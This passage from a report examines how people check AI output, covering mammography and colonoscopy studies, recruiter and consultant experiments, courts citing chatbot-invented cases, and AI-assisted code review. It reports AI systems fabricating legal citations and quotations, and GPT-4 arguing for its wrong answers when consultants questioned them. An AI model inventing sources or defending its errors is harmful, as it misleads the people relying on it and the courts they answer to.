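The contrast with Dratsch's experiment is even harder to interpret, because his readers faced wrong advice in 30% of the test cases. By the calculation above, making wrong advice rare would remove most of the damage to their average without any change in how they worked. A direct test would give radiologists the same software in two arrangements, for example one that shows its advice from the start and one that shows it only after they have recorded their own opinion. Showing advice late is a sensible precaution,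 but its benefit is unproven until someone runs that test on a large scale.

### What the trial could not detect

MASAI enrolled women for 20 months, but radiologists may become complacent over a longer period. They may check low-risk mammograms less carefully in their fifth year with the software than in their first, and they may also lose some of their unaided skill. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, which may be an early sign of complacency. Spending less time on the tagged mammograms may be sensible, since few of those women had cancer, but it would be dangerous if the software became less accurate.

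The results also come from only one AI system in one national programme. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of how well AI distinguishes mammograms with cancer from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.89, but they would expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A clinic that buys different software, or uses the same software with different X-ray machines, needs to test it on its own patients first. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started introducing AI-supported screening, and quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that the bar to getting started is fairly low.

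Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. The AI group had roughly 420 cancers, including interval cancers. If the software consistently overlooked a type of tumour that makes up 1 in 200 cancers, the trial would have contained about two such cases, too few to reveal a pattern. If many countries used that software, the same type of tumour would go undetected in all of them.

MASAI's arrangement is particularly vulnerable to this kind of failure. When the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist sees no mark on the tumour. The eye-tracking study suggests that they may be less likely to find it than a radiologist working without AI. The trial's overall results show that such cases were too rare to outweigh the benefits, but a software update or a new X-ray machine could make them more common.

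A screening programme could watch for this by sending a random sample of low-risk mammograms to a second radiologist who cannot see the AI's output. A 2% sample would preserve most of the reduction in workload. Cancer is rare among women with low-risk mammograms, so a single clinic would learn little from its sample, and regions that use the same software would need to pool their results.

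## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Researchers have tested how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after working with it. The Swedish trial did not run this kind of test on its radiologists after their months of reading mammograms with AI. In Poland, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in examinations without AI after their clinics introduced it. A later trial in Norway found no such decline.

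During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the bowel lining on a screen. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live image around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. The software can only mark what appears on the screen, so the doctor still has to look behind the folds in the lining.

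The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 136 doctors whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination. In 44 randomised trials, AI detection software raised the average rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Many of the additional adenomas were tiny, however. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

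Doctors need their own skill even when the software is always on, because any growth that both miss stays in the bowel. Spadaccini and colleagues report that the software has trouble detecting flat and serrated growths, probably because its training data contained too few of them.

### Fewer adenomas at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the software on or off by date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients and kept working without it on some days.

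The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

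This before-and-after comparison had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The workload changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The study covered 795 examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

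The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise it. The statistical adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The examinations *with* AI in the later period also give grounds for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the same doctors' 28.4% before they had the software. If doctors had only become worse at working without the software, the rate with it on should have been higher than before. Hurried work or patients with fewer adenomas would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. However, the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance.

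Someone who saw only the results from the later period would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors had become worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

The detection rates suggest that the five women among the endoscopists account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest fall. Unusually good results over three months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the best centres.

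The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change. They are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. To rule out a natural drift in performance, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But that argument also counts against a rapid loss of skill. A lapse of attention on days without the software seems more plausible and would be easier to reverse.

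### No lasting change in Norway

The Norwegian trial measured what happened after doctors had stopped using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

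Pedersen and colleagues calculated the share of the 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size and leaves out smaller adenomas.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

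The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards their combined detection rate was still higher than at the start, but mainly because three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between doctors, almost no gain remained (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That figure is not adjusted for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which tend to raise detection. The doctors were also still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. The change in patients and the doctors' ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software.

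For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that means anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the six doctors improved and three got worse, which is about what one would expect if there had been no real change.

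The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the software is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish study, which is the most prominent evidence for deskilling, and the Norwegian study, which is the best evidence against a lasting form of it.

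Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors paid little attention to the software, and doctors are unlikely to lose a skill because of a tool they barely use. These doctors did no better with the software than without it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, since its doctors performed examinations with and without AI over the same period. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single centre, that none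 of the doctors were beginners and that the research team included developers of the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

Together, these studies make it doubtful that AI generally causes a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. They are weaker evidence against a temporary decline in doctors who switch between working with and without it. Evidence from the rest of medicine does not settle the question either. Sánchez's review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning included only one that measured unaided skill after exposure to AI, the Polish colonoscopy study.

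### Doctors who train with AI

A doctor who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill that an older colleague could lose. Researchers can check for lost skill by comparing an experienced doctor's detection rate with their earlier rate. Trainees have no earlier rate, so researchers have to compare those taught with AI against those taught without it. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that the software could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

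The one direct comparison, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It compared three young endoscopists trained with detection software and three trained without it, all at a Polish centre. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers reviewed the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor performed without AI after qualifying.

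Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss. They appeared to take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although 38% of the withdrawal times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking the software's frequent false alarms taught the trainees to look more carefully.

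This result is less certain than the 6,000 examinations make it look, because it compares only six doctors. They were not assigned to their training at random, and they had various mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily reflect who happened to be in each group. The result does show that a doctor can train with AI and still reach a good standard without it.

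Trials with trainees usually measure their performance only while they are using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that doctors detected more adenomas when using AI. It identifies the effect on their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

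### Why doctors might see less

One proposed explanation is that doctors search the image less when software is searching it too. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues supports this. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, and they mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often. But the experiment measured doctors' behaviour only while the software was running, and nobody has shown that they keep searching less after it is turned off.

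In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov infer from the same eye-tracking experiment that doctors wait for the software's box instead of searching systematically. Shorter eye movements are consistent with waiting, but they could also mean that the doctor is watching the centre of the image efficiently. Better evidence for waiting comes from a mammography experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The Polish doctors could see that their software was off, so they would have had to carry over the habit of waiting from days when it was on.

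In another letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors shift their effort when software is used to detect polyps, perhaps to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This would be a sensible use of time while the software works, but a problem when it fails. The Polish study recorded neither eye movements nor withdrawal times, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

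*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that AI also distracts doctors with trivial growths. It points out that doctors in the study found larger adenomas more often without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. However, the study did not assign patients to AI at random, so differences between the patients could also explain these results.

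### Regular practice without the aid

Bainbridge's remedy for plant operators was a short period of manual control in every shift. Similarly, in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

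Several doctors want the same for colonoscopy. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees, and tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues would extend such practice to qualified doctors, in routine work or on a simulator, and have hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Some doctors now get little unaided practice. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US Veterans Affairs system, reported in AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters used the software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies.

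None of these studies tested whether scheduled practice preserves skill, and the Polish results are discouraging. After the software arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If the software caused their decline, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent that decline. Doctors who practise without the software might also need feedback on what they missed.

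Practising on patients without the software can also lead to more missed adenomas, whereas a pilot who flies by hand on a clear day adds little risk. Suppose a doctor turns the software off for 100 of 1,000 examinations. If it normally raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the randomised trials, about eight fewer patients will have an adenoma found. To make up for this, the practice would have to raise detection in the other 900 by 0.9 points. Practising on a simulator avoids this harm, and doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whom the software did not help, may miss no more adenomas without it.

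### A trial that would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. A crossover is awkward here because any lasting effect of AI would carry over into the period without it. A clearer design would randomly assign endoscopists to three groups for a year: one always using AI, one using it with scheduled unaided practice and feedback, and one never using it. Each clinic would assign patients to its doctors at random.

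All three groups would do a block of examinations without AI at the start, after three months and after a year. The researchers would record adenomas confirmed in the laboratory, advanced and serrated growths, and withdrawal times. Then they would remove the software and keep measuring for several months. Performance should recover quickly if attention had lapsed, and more slowly if skill had been lost.

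Patients could still benefit from AI during the unaided blocks. In a study that Spadaccini and colleagues describe, a second observer watched the software's output while the endoscopist worked without seeing it. In the new trial, the observer could point out a missed polyp after the endoscopist had passed it, and the researchers would still count it as a miss.

Detecting a six-point difference in detection rate between two groups would take roughly 800 unaided examinations in each, and a three-point difference about 3,400. These are minimums, because rates vary so much between doctors that the trial would also need dozens of doctors in each group. Studying trainees would take a separate trial that assigned them to learn with or without AI from their first supervised colonoscopy and followed them into independent practice.

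## Recruiters, consultants and lawyers who stopped checking

The Polish endoscopists may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to software that searched for them. People may also check less because checking no longer seems worth the trouble. The better an AI system is, the less often checking it reveals a mistake. Researchers have tested how recruiters and consultants behave in this position. Court records include about 2,200 cases so far in which somebody appears to have relied on false material from an AI system.

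### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide which candidates for a software engineering job were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answer for each. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

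He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions stated roughly how accurate the system was. Everyone judged the first 4 applications alone. The AI groups then used their system for the next 8, and all recruiters learned after each of these 12 decisions whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

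| AI system | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The figures for recruiters with AI are the average without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of the system's effect. Recruiters with the weaker AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions depends on a second measure, a score from 1 to 10 that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

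The difference in effort is much clearer, and it came from recruiters with the weaker AI working more. They spent ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI, while those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters without AI.

In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than recruiters with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Popular accounts go beyond this data. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, writes in Big Think that the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those without AI.

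Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, uses the same table to argue instead for taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The 85% system would have done far better without the recruiters, whose changes lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, although he is more confident about the result on time. The instructions gave different percentages for the two systems but also described them in slightly different words (the company had been "very pleased" with one system's candidates and "pleased" with the other's), so it is unclear which difference the recruiters were reacting to.

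### Why a better AI can lead to less checking

Dell'Acqua explains the behaviour with a simple model. A recruiter gains 1 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one. She can study the application, which subtracts *C* from her gain but in the model always reveals the right answer, or she can rely on the AI's advice. Studying is worthwhile only if the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than *C*.

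Suppose that *C* is 0.10. If the advice has a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter studies the application and always decides correctly. A better AI then cuts that chance to 8%. Studying is no longer worth the effort, so she follows the advice, and her error rate rises from zero to 8%. If the AI improves further, the error rate falls again. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between candidates, and the recruiter studies fewer of them when the AI is more precise.

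The recruiter is behaving sensibly, because following the advice is worth 0.92 to her and studying the application is worth only 0.90. But her employer gets more wrong decisions and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves. In this model even algorithm aversion helps, because a recruiter who underrates the AI studies more applications.

The model's weak point is its assumption that people who make the effort will find the right answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and argues that the basic tension would remain without it. But the real recruiters he studied were right only 72% of the time on their own, so they had a poor basis for overruling a system that was right 85% of the time.

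Recruiters with the better AI followed its advice about 74% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that in every 100 applications they corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 mistakes (a catch rate of roughly 52%) and wrongly overrode about 18 of its 85 right answers (a false override rate of roughly 22%). These figures are uncertain, because the same calculation for the weaker AI gives a catch rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe. Even so, the accuracy figures alone show that the recruiters' main problem with the better AI was rejecting too much good advice.

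The model fits better when a person who checks will usually find the truth, as when a lawyer looks up a court decision. In such cases, putting in less effort leads directly to errors that the person could have caught.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the language model GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

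The researchers also designed a task that the model would get wrong, using a tricky statistical issue and misleading data. According to Mollick's account in Big Think, consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, but those with AI only 60–70%. Some consultants with AI therefore accepted a wrong answer to a problem that most could have solved themselves.

A newer model might solve that problem easily, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A 2025 follow-up by Randazzo and colleagues is more useful for understanding why checking fails. When consultants questioned GPT-4's answers, the model often gave more arguments and data for its answer instead of correcting the mistake. A consultant who checks an answer by asking the same model about it can therefore become more convinced of the error.

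In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, written by the consultancy Deloitte. The review cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte corrected it, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The department that commissioned the review said its substance had not changed.

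Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found the errors after publication. One clue was a book he had never heard of, which the review attributed to a law professor at his university. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the false references, although anyone could have searched for the titles. This happened two years after the Robodebt inquiry warned the same government about removing people from automated welfare decisions.

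### The cases that ChatGPT invented

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than consultants do. They cite earlier court decisions, which anyone with a legal database can look up in minutes. The lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for it, and the other side benefits from finding its mistakes.

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first American federal case about material invented by AI in a court filing, according to Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing. A man had sued Avianca over an injury, and the airline had asked the court to dismiss the claim. His lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply, later explaining that their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with invented quotations.

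The two lawyers at first stood by the citations when the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned them. They submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He punished them less for the original mistake than for failing to check the citations and then defending them.

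The case received worldwide publicity, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that it would "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake. By May 2025 the *AI Hallucination Cases* database had changed his mind, and he called that hope naive (Willison, 2025).

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains that database, which lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on false AI-generated material. When Willison wrote, it held 116 cases from 12 countries. By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455, and by 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That is an average of five additions a day between those dates, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper also from October, gives a total of 2,203 cases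 from a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026.

The database covers dozens of countries, but 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) are American. Of these, Vaquill counted 885 in which the people at fault were representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The number involving an American lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

People who represent themselves in court are the least able to check AI output. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent a case. They may also gain the most from AI, since many cannot afford a lawyer.

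Most of the professional cases involve lawyers who work alone or at small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and identified 129 law firms and public offices behind the filings. Half were lawyers practising alone, another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than a thousand. But solo lawyers and small firms also make up much of the profession, so these shares do not show that their lawyers are more likely to make the mistake.

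Invented cases are also the easiest errors to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in the database. About 53% were citations of cases that did not exist, 26% misrepresented a real case, and 20% were false quotations. A quick search will confirm that a misrepresented case exists, so somebody has to read the decision to catch the error.

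The database omits false citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed. Charlotin includes warnings as well as punishments, and some cases in which a court suspected AI use but did not confirm it. Most entries for American lawyers do not name the AI tool. Most importantly, nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the database cannot be used to calculate what share of them contain fabricated material, or whether that share is rising.

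### Judges who signed invented citations

Judges have made the same mistake. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that a tracker had counted 16 judges among 1,345 incidents as of April 2026.

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named the wrong parties, quoted passages that were not in the law, cited an appeal decision that did not exist and relied on statements from fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). He replaced the order after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, but at first declined to explain the errors, MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports.

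In October 2025, after a senator asked about the order, Wingate explained that a law clerk had drafted it with the AI tool Perplexity and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. In a letter quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), he called this "a lapse in human oversight". His office normally put every draft through several reviews, including software that checks citations, but this draft had skipped them all. He has since required a second clerk to review each draft independently and to attach a printed copy of every case it cites.

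His explanation did not satisfy the appeals court, which in October 2026 called the order a "botch job" and moved the case to another judge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Dechert also describes a state judge in Oklahoma who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and cited two nonexistent cases.

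More judges could now make this mistake. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports a Northwestern University study in which over 60% of federal judges said they used AI in their work. Invented material can do more harm in a judge's order than in a lawyer's filing, because people have to obey the order and other courts may cite it.

### Why lawyers did not look

Checking one citation takes little time, but a long brief can contain dozens, and a lawyer has to read each decision to be sure it supports the argument. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, illness or caring duties, and little support. AI appeals to them because it saves time, but careful checking uses up some of that time.

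The person who signs a filing is often not the person who wrote it. In some of Pfefferkorn's cases, a local lawyer filed a brief that another firm had drafted. As with workslop, the signer and the drafter may each leave the checking to the other. If a junior lawyer has hidden their use of AI, the partner does not know that the draft may contain AI errors.

Invented citations also look real, with plausible names, dates and page numbers, and often a quotation that fits the argument. Before chatbots, a lawyer could assume that a colleague who quoted a decision had at least seen it, because making one up would have been deliberate fraud. Now an honest colleague may quote a decision that a chatbot invented.

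Some lawyers trusted commercial legal research tools. These tools search a database of real cases before they answer, which reduces made-up answers but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. In a federal appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using one from Westlaw, a major legal publisher.

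*Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Lawyers may also have thought nobody would notice. The evidence for this is indirect, because court decisions rarely record how likely a lawyer thought it was that they would be caught. But a lawyer who files several unchecked briefs without a complaint comes to believe that skipping the check is safe, much as a plant operator becomes complacent after months without a fault. One New York lawyer in Pfefferkorn's sample had four cases within 30 days.

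### Opponents as reviewers

In *Mata* and in Wingate's case, lawyers for the other side challenged the false material. They had a much stronger motive to check than the author's own colleagues did. A partner who finds an invented case in a draft has to delay the filing and do more work, whereas an opponent who finds one can discredit the whole argument. Deloitte's review had no opposing side to check it, so its errors remained until an outside expert happened to read it.

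The database does not record who noticed each error, so it cannot show how often opponents did, but some miss them. ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis case in which a lawyer failed to check his opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictitious. The court called his failure "troubling" and said that the court should not be the "last line of defense", but did not punish him because he had cited no false cases himself.

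Review by an opponent is also limited because people who represent themselves may have no database to search, and in some proceedings nobody appears for the other side. When an opponent's lawyer does the checking, the opponent's client pays for it instead of the lawyer who used AI. An employer who wants similar scrutiny inside a firm would need a reviewer who gains by finding errors and loses nothing if the work is late.

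### Is the problem small?

American courts receive millions of new cases a year, so even 2,200 decisions worldwide are a tiny share. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) considers this objection, using a count of 719 cases from the end of 2025. The objection is a fair reply to the claim that invented cases have overrun the courts, and most filings probably contain none.

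Judging how well lawyers check AI requires the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations, not the share of all filings. Neither the number of AI-assisted filings nor the number of those with invented citations is known. A court could estimate this share by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and asking their authors whether they had used AI.

A low rate in court would also be weak reassurance about other workplaces. Lawyers can check cases against a searchable record, are personally liable for errors, and face opponents with a reason to look for them. A company's internal report may have none of these safeguards, and its false claims may be harder to recognise than a nonexistent case, so the people who rely on it may never learn that it was wrong.

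### Do sanctions deter?

Judges have increased the penalties since 2023. *Who Checks the Citations?* cites a court that found earlier, lighter punishments insufficient. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest amount in the database for a case involving an American lawyer is about $110,000, in Oregon, although the amounts can include the other side's legal fees.

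These are exceptions. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a monetary amount in 158, with a median of $3,000. Judges also disagree about what the conduct deserves. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which one judge said there was an "astonishing number" of bad citations, but his two colleagues only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

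Fines of this size may not change much, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that checking a brief costs a lawyer $200 of time, that 10% of unchecked AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case, and that somebody notices half of those. An unchecked brief then has a 5% chance of being caught, so checking saves the lawyer money only if the average penalty for a detected invention exceeds $4,000. If a better AI cuts the share of briefs with inventions to 1%, the penalty has to exceed $40,000. This example adds a fine to Dell'Acqua's model, and it shows that a fixed penalty gives people less reason to check as the AI improves.

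Lawyers also risk losing clients, their reputation and sometimes their licence, which for many will matter more than the fine. Yet some keep filing invented citations even after a warning. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 such citations, many filed after he learned of the problem. He argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the invented ones.

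The rising count does not prove that sanctions have failed. Lawyers' use of AI has probably grown quickly, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the count could rise even if each lawyer became more careful. Cases involving American lawyers grew about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, while the 2026 total is on course to be a little over twice that of 2025. Deterrence may have contributed to the slowdown, but fifteenfold growth could hardly have continued anyway. A better test would compare the share of false citations in similar courts before and after some introduced heavier penalties.

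Sanctions seem to give lawyers a reason to be honest after they are caught. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts that said they would probably or possibly have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. This incentive can limit the damage from a false citation, but it does not make anyone check before filing.

*Commit or Abstain?* reports two of the newest proposals for rules on filing. The State Bar of California would explicitly require lawyers to verify that every cited authority exists and is accurate, and Texas would treat a signature as a statement that the citations are not fabricated. Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, so the new wording will mainly help those who did not realise what that duty involved.

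Courts could detect more fabricated citations by running every filing through citation-checking software when it arrives. Charlotin has an interest in this idea because he has developed such a checker, but software can easily check every filing for cases that do not exist. People would still have to judge whether the real cases support the argument, and resist treating a clean result as proof that they do.

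## A software company that told its engineers to double their output

At many software companies, a programmer cannot change the product until another programmer approves the change. AI coding tools have strained this check by producing code faster than people can read it. At one company that set out to double its engineers' output, AI took over much of the reviewing, and the managers' chosen measure of success did not capture this shift.

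### Pull requests and code review

Programmers usually work on a separate copy of the code, so an unfinished change cannot break the product. When the change is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main code. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal and can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections, approve it or reject it. After approval, somebody merges the change into the main code.

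Suppose a pull request adds a box for discount codes to a shop's checkout page. The reviewer might notice that a customer could use the same code ten times, or that another team has already built such a box. Review also means that a second person understands the change, which helps if its author leaves.

### The order and the data

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers with a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened next. The paper does not name the company, which sells customer-support software to other businesses.

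Such orders are common, and some are stricter. Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

The company gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code each month.

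The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because the early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, a 30% increase, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a 10% increase. The estimated effect of AI is then an increase of about 18% (26 divided by 22).

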